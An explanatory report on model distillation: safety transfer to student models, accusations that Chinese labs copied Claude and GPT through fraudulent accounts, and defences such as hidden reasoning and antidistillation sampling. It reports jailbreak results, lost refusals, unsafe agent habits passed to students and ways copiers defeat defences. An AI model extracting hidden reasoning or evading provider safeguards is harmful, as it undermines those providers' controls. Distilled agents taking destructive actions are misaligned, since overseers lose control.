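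People disagree about whether a student model can overtake its teacher. Gudibande and colleagues thought the teacher's ability set a rough upper limit for imitators. Interconnects gives Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as a counterexample. Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. But Anthropic had full access to both models and could add any further training it wanted. An outsider that trains only on text from a rival's API should expect to stay behind, unless its own training adds something the teacher lacks.

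### Do safeguards carry over?

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many also run separate software that checks what goes in and comes out, which a copier does not get. DeepSeek's filter for R1 runs as part of its service, so neither a downloaded copy of R1 nor a model trained on R1's answers includes it. When DeepSeek tested R1 with 1,120 safety questions, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of them without the filter and 8.5% with it. When the researchers added jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's safety training, the rates were 85.9% without the filter and 4.3% with it.

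Refusals that the teacher learned in training may not carry over either. Samples that demonstrate mathematics and programming contain few harmful requests, so the student sees few examples of the teacher refusing them. Training on such samples can also weaken refusals that the student learned earlier. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this effect. It also reports that one of R1's students, with 8 billion parameters, complied with 44% of the harmful requests for which it finished its reasoning, before any further fine-tuning.

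*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with the chat models they were made from. On a set of adversarial requests, safety scores fell from 80% for the chat models to 20% for the distilled reasoning models. The distilled models also gave stereotyped answers more often (10.5% against 4.9%). Their use of toxic language hardly changed, and they leaked personal information less often. All the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

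Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), researchers at the telecoms company China Unicom, got mixed results when they tested all six R1 students on a Chinese safety benchmark. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, they compared each student with a chat model they believed it was derived from. Four students were worse at recognising risky content in multiple-choice questions, with the largest drop from 91.6% to 81.9%. The other two improved by 3 and 7 points. But when the researchers asked risky questions directly, four of the six students gave harmful answers less often than the chat models they were compared with. The other two got worse, but only from zero to about 1%.

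A student can pick up some of its teacher's caution if the samples show it. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitators became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's conversations, which included its refusals. But training on a teacher's safe answers does not always make the student safe. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that R1's students still answered many harmful requests after fine-tuning on R1's safe responses, apparently because the reasoning before R1's refusals often failed to recognise the harm or considered complying. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that for some requests, whether a student of R1 refused depended on the first sentence of its reasoning. The paper suggests that imitation may teach a student to write something that looks like deliberation but does not fully work as deliberation.

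A teacher model's tendency to accept or avoid harm can also pass to the student through answers unrelated to safety. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained one version of a Qwen model to accept risks to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid them. Both versions answered the same science and maths questions, and Tang and Yen trained the students only on correct answers. In test scenarios where a business goal conflicted with human safety, one student avoided the harmful option 59% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31% after learning from the other. The two teachers' word choices differed at only about 2% of positions in the text. When Tang and Yen left those positions out of the training, the gap between students shrank but did not disappear.

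This effect was weaker with a second family of teachers, and it did not consistently change how often students refused openly harmful requests. Other experiments suggest that general habits pass from teacher to student more easily than rare, specific ones.

- *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that students of an unsafe agent tended towards destructive actions when their instructions were ambiguous, but mostly still obeyed explicit prohibitions. Inspecting the training data would not have revealed the problem.
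- *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) found that a teacher's record of actions was enough to pass on good behaviour, since the students of a teacher that followed its rules followed them too.
- *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested teachers with a hidden trigger that made them refuse. Students that learned from text inherited little of this, while students that saw the teacher's probabilities could inherit much more.

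If ordinary refusals behave like the triggered ones, someone who copies a model using only text from its API will get less of that model's safety training than a company that distils its own model. Nobody has shown this directly for frontier models.

A student's owner can add safeguards afterwards. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned R1 and its six students on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety instructions with reasoning. The models then refused risky questions about 18 percentage points more often, with no noticeable drop in their reasoning scores. This extra training costs little compared with building the student, but a rival who copies a model for its skills, or a criminal who wants one that never refuses, doesn't need to do it.

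## How much have rival labs gained by copying?

A company that distils a rival's model against the rival's terms has less to work with than DeepSeek had when it distilled its own R1. Since January 2025, American AI companies and the US government have accused Chinese companies of unauthorised distillation on a growing scale. The evidence that copying took place is fairly good, but there is much weaker evidence of how much it helped, because the accusers see only records of who used their own models, and outsiders cannot inspect the accused companies' training data.

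### The dispute over R1

OpenAI previewed o1, the best-known early model that reasoned at length before answering, in September 2024 and released the full version that December. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. OpenAI soon told journalists that it had some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, called the evidence "substantial". According to Just Security, in 2024 security staff at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had seen people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

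None of this showed outsiders what DeepSeek had done with the data, and Fortune (2025) expected OpenAI to find distillation difficult to prove. OpenAI hid o1's actual reasoning, but the step-by-step answers customers saw might still have helped train a rival. A model's own behaviour is also poor evidence, because a chatbot may call itself ChatGPT only because its training data included web pages full of ChatGPT's answers.

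DeepSeek answered the accusation when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper in September 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that the team clarified what data it had used in response to reviewers' comments. DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3, the model from which it built R1, was trained on many web pages containing answers from those models, but said it had not included the answers deliberately.

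Other researchers can partly test this reply. DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero from V3 by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning to imitate. Its score on the AIME mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, nearly as high as R1's. Other groups have since improved smaller models by similar methods. This shows that R1 could have reached roughly its level without OpenAI's outputs, though it doesn't prove that DeepSeek never used them.

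DeepSeek may have learned more from o1's existence than from its answers. OpenAI had shown that a model could improve greatly by reasoning for longer, and had said it used reinforcement learning to achieve this. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that several labs produced reasoning models within months of o1, some using several times less computing power. Smyth thought the bombing of Hiroshima had helped other countries in the same way, by removing doubt about whether the effort would succeed.

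### Three accusations in February 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on American models. OpenAI said it had detected new methods for evading its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In a passage quoted by a Reuters report in The News, OpenAI said it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways around its restrictions and reaching its models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. This is evidence about access, but it doesn't show how the outputs affected DeepSeek's own models.

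On the same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Google's Gemini model reveal its full reasoning. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that somebody wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It blamed private companies and researchers around the world for such campaigns but named none of them. Google also said its systems recognised this campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning, so whoever ran it may have gained little.

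Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but on 23 February 2026 its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and Claude's answer, from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and 13 million to MiniMax.

Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, the technical data attached to requests, and reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. Some of the Moonshot data matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly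 half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Outsiders can check MiniMax's product plans but not the rest of Anthropic's evidence. OpenAI's separate accusation against DeepSeek gives Anthropic's account some support. Later summaries add little evidence because they draw on the same reports. For example, CNAS (2026), an American think tank, cited Anthropic and OpenAI as having documented copying by named Chinese companies.

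Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion. It has long supported American limits on selling advanced chips to China, and it argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for those limits because rapid Chinese progress depended "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic had good evidence for its counts of exchanges but gave no measurement to support its claim about progress.

### Nearly 190 million exchanges

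The US government took up the accusations that spring. On 23 April the White House sent federal agencies a memo in which its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused actors based mainly in China of using proxy accounts to copy American models, Axios reported. According to TechRadar, the State Department sent its diplomats a cable that mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and told them to raise the matter with other governments.

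Anthropic then accused a much larger company, Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that develops the Qwen models. In a letter to lawmakers, described by Lawfare, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Its September report on misuse put the number at more than 151 million for May to July and gave counts for four other companies.

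| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collected Claude's reasoning to train Qwen models |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Passed on requests from some users of coding tools and extracted Claude's reasoning |
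| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collected reasoning, but mostly had Claude clean up text it had already collected |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own customers' conversations to Claude |

The total is nearly 190 million. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. It accused MiniMax of setting up a shell company that resold access to American models, apparently to collect customers' prompts and the models' responses.

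Anthropic attributed the campaigns to particular companies "with high confidence", but the boundaries between the campaigns are uncertain. Anthropic reported that Chinese labs often reach Claude through the same proxy services, and that some of the accounts it assigned to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

The copying also exposed the copiers' customers. To get answers from Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their customers' requests without telling them, so an American rival saw material that those customers thought they were sending to a Chinese company. One Moonshot user, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese army, had uploaded surveillance data about a single person. DeepSeek forwarded requests containing working login details for a Russian government database.

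### The dates in the government's advisory

The strongest official accusation came on 8 September 2026, in an advisory on "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies (2026) from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said they had taken billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of this, a weaker claim than that it directed the copying. The Chinese government has rejected such accusations.

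The agencies listed the American models that each company had copied, and some of their dates do not fit the public release dates. They wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates V3 to December 2024 and R1 to January 2025.

| When the American models came out | Models on the agencies' list for DeepSeek |
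|---|---|
| Before V3 | GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini" |
| February to June 2025, after R1 | Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, "GPT-4 Nano" |
| July to September 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

At most three of the twelve listed models could have contributed to R1 as DeepSeek first released it. None of those three was built to reason at length, and o1, the model at the centre of the original dispute, is not on the list. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came out too late for the period the agencies gave.

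The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek kept updating V3 and R1 during 2025, and a V3 update from that December could have drawn on every model in the table. But the period would still be wrong, and readers would learn little from the list about the R1 that alarmed American companies in January. Similarly, the MiniMax entry lists Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, as a source for M2, which came out in October. Again, the agencies may have meant an update.

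The agencies' claim that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its newest model, Kimi K3, is also doubtful. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*), and Moonshot released K3 in July. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who helped build the open model Olmo 3, judged that Fable 5 probably came too late to affect K3 (*How distillation is used today*). Anthropic's own September report gives the claim little support. It says that only one of its cases involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and the attempt on Fable that it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's safeguards.

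Moonshot's list also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Its permissive licence lets anyone train on its answers, so Moonshot's use of it is not evidence of wrongdoing.

These errors do not disprove the campaigns, and Anthropic's counts are separate, far more precise evidence of them. But we cannot tell from the agencies' lists which American model contributed to which Chinese one.

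### Why exchanges do not measure gain

In February 2026, Lambert used Anthropic's first counts to estimate in Interconnects how much training data the Chinese companies had collected. He assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The 16.4 million exchanges attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax would then come to roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens.

Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset, by comparison, had 20 billion, and Lambert thought making it ten times larger would be reasonable. The collected data could therefore have meaningfully improved the two companies' models. But he thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect and were probably the work of a small team.

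The estimate depends heavily on the length of an exchange. If the average were 1,000 tokens, still a fairly long answer, the total would be about 16 billion tokens, less than the Olmo 3 dataset. Exchanges in a long coding session are far longer, but much of each one usually repeats the conversation so far, so adding up their lengths counts the same text many times.

By Lambert's assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 75 to 190 times as many as the Olmo 3 dataset. Alibaba is unlikely to have gained in proportion. Lambert later estimated that a typical dataset of this kind has around a million prompts with high-quality answers. Alibaba collected roughly 150 times that number of exchanges, so it must have discarded most of them or used them for something else.

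Many exchanges with Claude never became examples for a student model to imitate. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and showed customers the answers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it already had. One lab sent more than 12,000 requests only to test ways of extracting Claude's reasoning, and Claude rejected most of them. Lambert thought most distillation was fairly benign, with a company using many tokens to refine a small amount of its own data.

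The benefit of extra examples also levels off, as Muennighoff and colleagues found with s1. Epoch AI calculated that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion from Claude, 25 times as many, but there is no reason to think that this made its models 25 times better.

Counts can also understate the gain. They include only traffic that a company detected and attributed. They leave out transcripts that labs bought from resellers, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, and may miss campaigns against other American companies. DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July was about 80 times its count in February, so Lambert's early judgement that DeepSeek's use was too small to matter may no longer hold.

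The best evidence would be a comparison between two versions of the same model, one trained with the copied data and one without, but only the accused companies could make that comparison. Anthropic said that in its own research, distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and agentic tasks with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected, but it published no figures. The experiments with models distilled from R1 make the claim believable for particular skills, but they do not show how much a company gains when it already has a strong model and its own training programme.

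### Is distillation the core of these labs' work?

The agencies claimed that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, inferring this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the companies gained, so scale cannot support such a strong conclusion without evidence of how they build their models.

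Lambert's main objection is that a lab that copies still has to do its own reinforcement learning, because another model's answers cannot replace its own model's attempts. He said in February that the Chinese companies' published research showed they had excellent systems for this training, and he doubted that distillation was crucial to their results.

The labs' technical reports mostly fit this picture. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on example answers, then used reinforcement learning across coding, images, reasoning and agentic tasks, and Zhipu's GLM-5 went through three successive stages of reinforcement learning (Interconnects). Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) found that the teachers in the distillation described in the new reports are usually a lab's own models. DeepSeek trained a specialist version of V4 for each subject, then had one model learn from all of them.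 The teachers scored every token the student generated, which a rival's API doesn't normally allow.

A company that trained on a rival's outputs against the rival's terms would have good reason to leave this out of its report, so some example answers could have come from Claude or GPT without the reports mentioning it. The reports do show that the companies did a great deal of other work.

Anthropic's September report weakens Lambert's argument in one respect. The student model has to make its own attempts, but a rival's model can help with almost all of the surrounding work. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build the simulated settings in which its models practise. Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, and judge other models' answers. Lambert himself wrote that good prompts are often the hardest part of the data to get, especially those with carefully designed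 settings for later reinforcement learning. Some of Claude's value to these companies may thus have come from its help in preparing their training, which would not appear in any comparison of writing styles.

In *How distillation is used today*, written after Kimi K3 came out, Lambert said he thought copied reasoning mattered most when a model was first learning to reason in a new subject. For example, on a physics benchmark where American labs were far ahead, good answers from a frontier model could get a lab started, but its model would need many further steps to match K3. Because those later steps now contribute more of the final performance, he concluded that distillation was becoming less important.

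Lambert also noted that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. People who publish open training recipes have struggled to use the most capable models as teachers, and sometimes a smaller one has worked better. If so, Chinese labs may be able to get much of what they need from open-weight models without breaking anyone's terms. Lambert did accept one sign of copying. Some Chinese models call themselves Claude, which he thought came from training directly on Claude's reasoning text. Outsiders can check whether a model calls itself Claude, but stray text from the web could also cause this.

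In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu together. Epoch AI guessed, from patchy evidence, that distillation could let a lab get close to a frontier model's broad abilities with several times less computing, but probably not ten times less. Distilling from R1, for instance, seemed to reduce the computing needed by several times on a science test and by hundreds of times or more on a mathematics test, so the estimated gain depends heavily on the benchmark.

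Even a threefold saving would be very valuable to a company with a tenth of its rival's resources. Lambert argued that paying for answers from an API gives a lab the use of computing power it cannot buy, and is much easier than smuggling thousands of chips. So it would probably also be wrong to call distillation a minor supplement. But Epoch AI also found that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which would be surprising if they mainly copied.

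Copying probably matters more to some companies than others. Interconnected, a blog on technology and China, argued that independent labs distil because they lack data, and that China's large technology companies need to do so much less. When the article appeared, Anthropic had not accused any large company. It later accused Alibaba, in by far its largest case by number of exchanges, which suggests that companies with plenty of data are still tempted to distil.

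### What the gap between open and closed models can show

Another way to estimate the gain is to measure how far companies are behind the rivals they are accused of copying. Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so researchers often compare open models with closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from a set of benchmark scores that the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI found a larger gap for cybersecurity skills alone.

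On the tests that Raschka used, the developer of a closed model has about three months before a rival offers roughly the same performance for free. This matters to the developer whether the rival copied the model or caught up independently.

The gap cannot show why the followers are so close. A lab that learned only from its rivals' answers would always stay somewhat behind them, but so would a lab that did its own research with less computing power. Epoch AI found in April that the lag had been roughly constant, and attributed this to the difference in computing power, which had not changed much either. Smuggled or rented chips, published research and researchers who change jobs could also keep the gap small.

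The difference between Kimi and Ergo also doesn't measure what Moonshot gained from Claude. Moonshot and Amazon have different staff, budgets and aims, and nobody knows how K3.1 Pro would have scored without the copied data.

A gap measured in months also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. If closed models improve twice as fast, the same gap in ability amounts to half as many months. Lambert thought Chinese labs' approach to benchmarks made their models look closer to the frontier than they were, and Epoch AI suspected that distilled models do better on popular tests than in general use. This may partly explain why the gap is wider in cybersecurity than in overall scores.

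Comparisons with publicly sold models leave out stronger ones that companies have not released, so a rival that matches everything an American company sells may still be well behind its best models. Anthropic reported no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public could not use.

A change in the gap after a company made copying harder would be more informative than the gap itself. If distillation were the core of the Chinese labs' work, they should fall further behind after losing access to the reasoning of new American models, especially in subjects where they depended most on those models. Researchers would still have to separate this effect from changes in chip supply and in the pace of American research.

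## Which defences against copying hold up?

During 2026 American AI companies made their models harder to copy by hiding more of each model's reasoning, and by looking for and banning accounts that seem to be collecting training data. Researchers have also worked on altering a model's answers so that another model trained on them learns less, and on marking answers so that the owner can recognise a copy.

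Defending against copying is difficult because, as Jiang (2026) argued in *DistillGuard*, any answer useful to an honest user is also useful for training a student model. A defence therefore has to make the student model much worse while leaving honest users with nearly the same service.

### Hiding the reasoning

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says attempts to extract the reasoning that providers hide or summarise are among the most urgent kinds of unauthorised distillation.

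Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that student models trained on full reasoning scored 80.4% on a coding test, while those trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore lowered the copy's score by 8.6 points, but the copy still solved most of the problems.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a similar combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI trained student models for programming and defensive security work. In OpenAI's tests, the models trained on exact reasoning traces outperformed those trained only on summaries, even after both groups had a little reinforcement learning.

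But a student model can learn a lot from what remains visible. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, trained a small, 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the visible outputs and reasoning summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. On AppWorld, which tests agents on everyday tasks in simulated apps, the student's success rate rose from 7% to 48%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real bugs in open-source software, it rose from 3% to 28%.

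In another of their experiments, the student's score on AppWorld rose from 7% to 18% when it learned only from the actions of an open-weight Qwen teacher, and to 35% when it also saw short summaries of the teacher's reasoning. A provider that wanted to reveal less could stop showing summaries, but it cannot hide an agent's actions from the customer who asked for them.

These students were small and started near zero, so a company with a strong model of its own would have less to gain. Only OpenAI has GPT-5.6 Luna's full reasoning, so outsiders cannot measure how much more the students would have learned from it. Still, *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) also found that students learned a meaningful amount from summaries written by commercial frontier models.

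Hiding reasoning also hurts honest customers. O'Shei objected that they pay for the reasoning and need it to check agents that work for a long time without supervision. He conceded that reasoning is not always a reliable guide to what an agent will do, but said it is often the first sign that something has gone wrong. Hiding it to slow down rivals therefore also makes it harder for customers to stop an agent before it deletes something important.

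### Anthropic's 90 to 99%

A model needs its earlier reasoning to work through a long conversation. Anthropic's API encrypts this reasoning and returns it to the customer, whose program sends it back with the next request. According to the newsletter weijinresearch, researchers recovered reasoning that providers had returned in encrypted form, and the cryptographer Matthew Green informed OpenAI and Anthropic.

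On 12 October 2026 Anthropic reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data copiers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a more precise claim, that the number of reasoning tokens copiers extracted was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts.

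The figure is an estimate of how much hidden reasoning copiers obtained from Claude, not of how much worse their models became. Anthropic can count only the copying it detects, so a missed campaign would make the reduction look larger than it was. The figure also leaves out Claude's final answers, records of tool use and grading of other models' work, which were a large part of what Chinese companies had taken.

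Even a 99% reduction might leave enough to be useful. One per cent of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would be 1.5 million, more than Lambert's estimate for a typical fine-tuning dataset. This comparison is rough because many of those exchanges probably yielded no usable reasoning even before the change. But s1 needed only 1,000 reasoning traces, so a small number can be enough if the copier chooses its questions well.

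OpenAI's main figure comes from an internal test. O'Shei reports that attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI has therefore stopped nearly all the methods its testers tried, but copiers who find that these fail will look for others. Anthropic's estimate is better evidence on this point, because it concerns real copiers who had every reason to look for a way around the new defences, although by October they had not had long to do so.

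### What honest developers pay

Anthropic's classifiers, programs that look for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). A developer whose honest request is flagged may have to pay for it without getting an answer. At an error rate just under 0.1%, a developer who sent a million requests would lose almost 1,000.

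Defences can also cause problems for developers whose programs change a conversation partway through. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether the conversation sent back with a piece of encrypted reasoning is the one that produced it. If the program has changed the instructions, the tools or the earlier messages, the API returns an error. Many legitimate programs make such changes when they shorten the older part of a long conversation to save money, insert reminders, or add a tool halfway through a task.

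Anthropic has built replacements for the most common of these practices, but developers have to rewrite their programs to use them. Until then, they can tell the API to discard the affected reasoning. Claude then continues without it and may write many more tokens, which the developer pays for.

Anthropic phased in the change. For four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, it applies only to API accounts created since 31 August 2026, the group in which Anthropic saw the highest concentration of copying. For its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, it applies to everyone.

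On some models, only the account that produced encrypted reasoning, or a linked account, can now use it. This protects customers too, because anyone who finds a leaked transcript cannot extract the private information in the reasoning. It also makes bans more effective, because copiers cannot easily move the transcripts they collected to a new account after Anthropic closes the old one.

### Altering what the student reads

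A provider can also alter the answers themselves, and Jiang tested nine ways of doing this. The teacher, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, answered 3,000 mathematics questions, 3,000 programming questions and 4,000 more open-ended ones. Jiang trained a student, an older Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, on each altered set of answers. Each student then attempted 500 competition mathematics problems, 164 programming problems and 80 conversations, with the conversations scored out of 10 by another model.

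The table shows the strongest version of each kind of alteration. The last column shows how much worse the teacher's own answers become for honest users, averaged across the same three tests.

| Change to the teacher's answers | Student's mathematics | Student's programming | Student's conversation | Loss to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | none |
| Heavy rewording | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
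| Wrong answers to 30% of questions | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Answers cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Worked steps removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |

Removing the worked steps was the only defence that hurt the student much, and it did so only in mathematics. Jiang suggested that the defences do little to protect code because a finished program already contains the reasoning behind it. Some defences hurt honest users more than the copier. When the teacher deliberately gave wrong answers to 30% of the questions, its mathematics score fell from 78% to about 60%, while the student's fell by about one point.

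The result for removing worked steps is hard to interpret because the software probably spoiled many of the answers as well as shortening them. The teacher's own mathematics score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, but deleting the steps before a correct final answer doesn't make it wrong. A student trained on spoiled answers would do badly for that reason too.

Jiang's test also differs from what companies do. A commercial model reasons in private, then gives the customer an answer that usually includes an explanation. Jiang's teacher had its private reasoning switched off, so the steps Jiang removed were the explanation. The experiment therefore does not show that hiding private reasoning would halve a student's score or ruin the answers for customers. The loss was much smaller in Anthropic's comparison, where students saw summaries instead of nothing.

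The student was already a capable model, so it may have learned little from the teacher even without a defence, leaving little gain for a defence to prevent. The differences in programming are also small, with only four problems separating 91.5% from 93.9%.

### Choosing words that teach less

Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed a more sophisticated approach, antidistillation sampling, in 2025. As the teacher writes, their software estimates at each step which words would help a student learn and makes the teacher less likely to choose them. The provider does not know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in.

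Allouah and colleagues derived a cheaper version of the same idea from a simple model of the contest between teacher and student. Suppose that the value of a word to a student is v. They showed that the provider's best response is to multiply the teacher's probability for that word by e^(−λv), where λ sets the strength of the defence, and then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If v is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the stand-in's, the rule becomes

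new probability ∝ (teacher's probability)^(1−λ) × (stand-in's probability)^λ

The defended teacher picks each word from a compromise between its own probabilities and those of a weaker stand-in model. The compromise is a weighted geometric average, rescaled to total 100%. Suppose the teacher continues "The soup was too" with "hot" 70% of the time, "salty" 29% and "blue" 1%, while the stand-in gives these words 50%, 10% and 40%. With a weight λ of 0.65 on the stand-in, the compromise is about 69%, 18% and 13%. The teacher now writes "salty" less often, so its output reveals less of what the stand-in lacks. But it also writes "blue" far more often, and honest customers get the same text as the copier.

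The two defences look effective against a student that trains on all the answers equally. Allouah and colleagues then tested an adaptive student, which gives more weight to the answers that help it most. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek's R1, and the student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems.

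| Test | Defence | Teacher's score | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Time the teacher needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1 |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9 times as long |
| GSM8K | Compromise with a stand-in | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6 times as long |
| MATH | None | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1 |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9 times as long |
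| MATH | Compromise with a stand-in | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3 times as long |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling seems to lower the copier's accuracy by 23 points. But it lowers the adaptive student's accuracy by only 5 points, about as much as it lowers the teacher's, and honest users wait almost three times as long for answers. The defence that needs less computation does slightly better and leaves reasoning that is easier to follow, according to a Claude model that scored the traces and a human who checked 30 of them. Neither defence protects enough to justify its drawbacks. Allouah and colleagues described their figures as a lower limit on what copiers could recover, because their student only reweighted answers it already had and asked no further questions.

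Other researchers rewrite the reasoning after the teacher model has finished it. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues proposed this in 2026 but tested it only against a student model that trained on the rewritten traces without altering them. Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting can badly reduce the quality of the reasoning, so this defence too may make the model much less useful to users.

### The assumed copier decides the verdict

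Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argued in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that nobody can judge whether a defence works without first specifying what the copier can do. They described a copier by how many requests it can make, how many different questions it has, and what the API lets it do and see. Almost every earlier test had assumed a copier that asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back.

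Savani and colleagues reported that antidistillation sampling reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% while reducing the teacher's by 20%. A later test used the same teacher and student on 5,231 school mathematics questions. It included only settings in which the teacher still answered at least 70% of the questions correctly, since customers would be unlikely to pay for a less accurate model.

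Simple cleaning of the collected text recovered much of the difference, and a copier can do this on its own computers without the provider's knowledge. When the copier could also make two requests per question, the defence lost nearly all its effect at the three mildest of the five settings. When the API offered one extra input option, a copier with enough requests recovered almost everything at all five. Some companies offer this option, but Anthropic removed it from Claude starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

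Libon and colleagues argued that the defence makes it difficult for a provider to limit the number of requests, because the teacher gets more answers wrong and honest customers have to ask again. A provider that lets them do so must give a copier the same allowance, and at the stronger settings that was enough for the student to recover almost completely.

These experiments used small models and school mathematics, so their results might not carry over to a company copying a frontier model's agentic work. Libon and colleagues also chose a defence whose weaknesses were fairly easy to find. But evidence from other fields supports their general point. Protections for image classifiers, artists' pictures and chatbots have repeatedly failed against attackers who knew about them.

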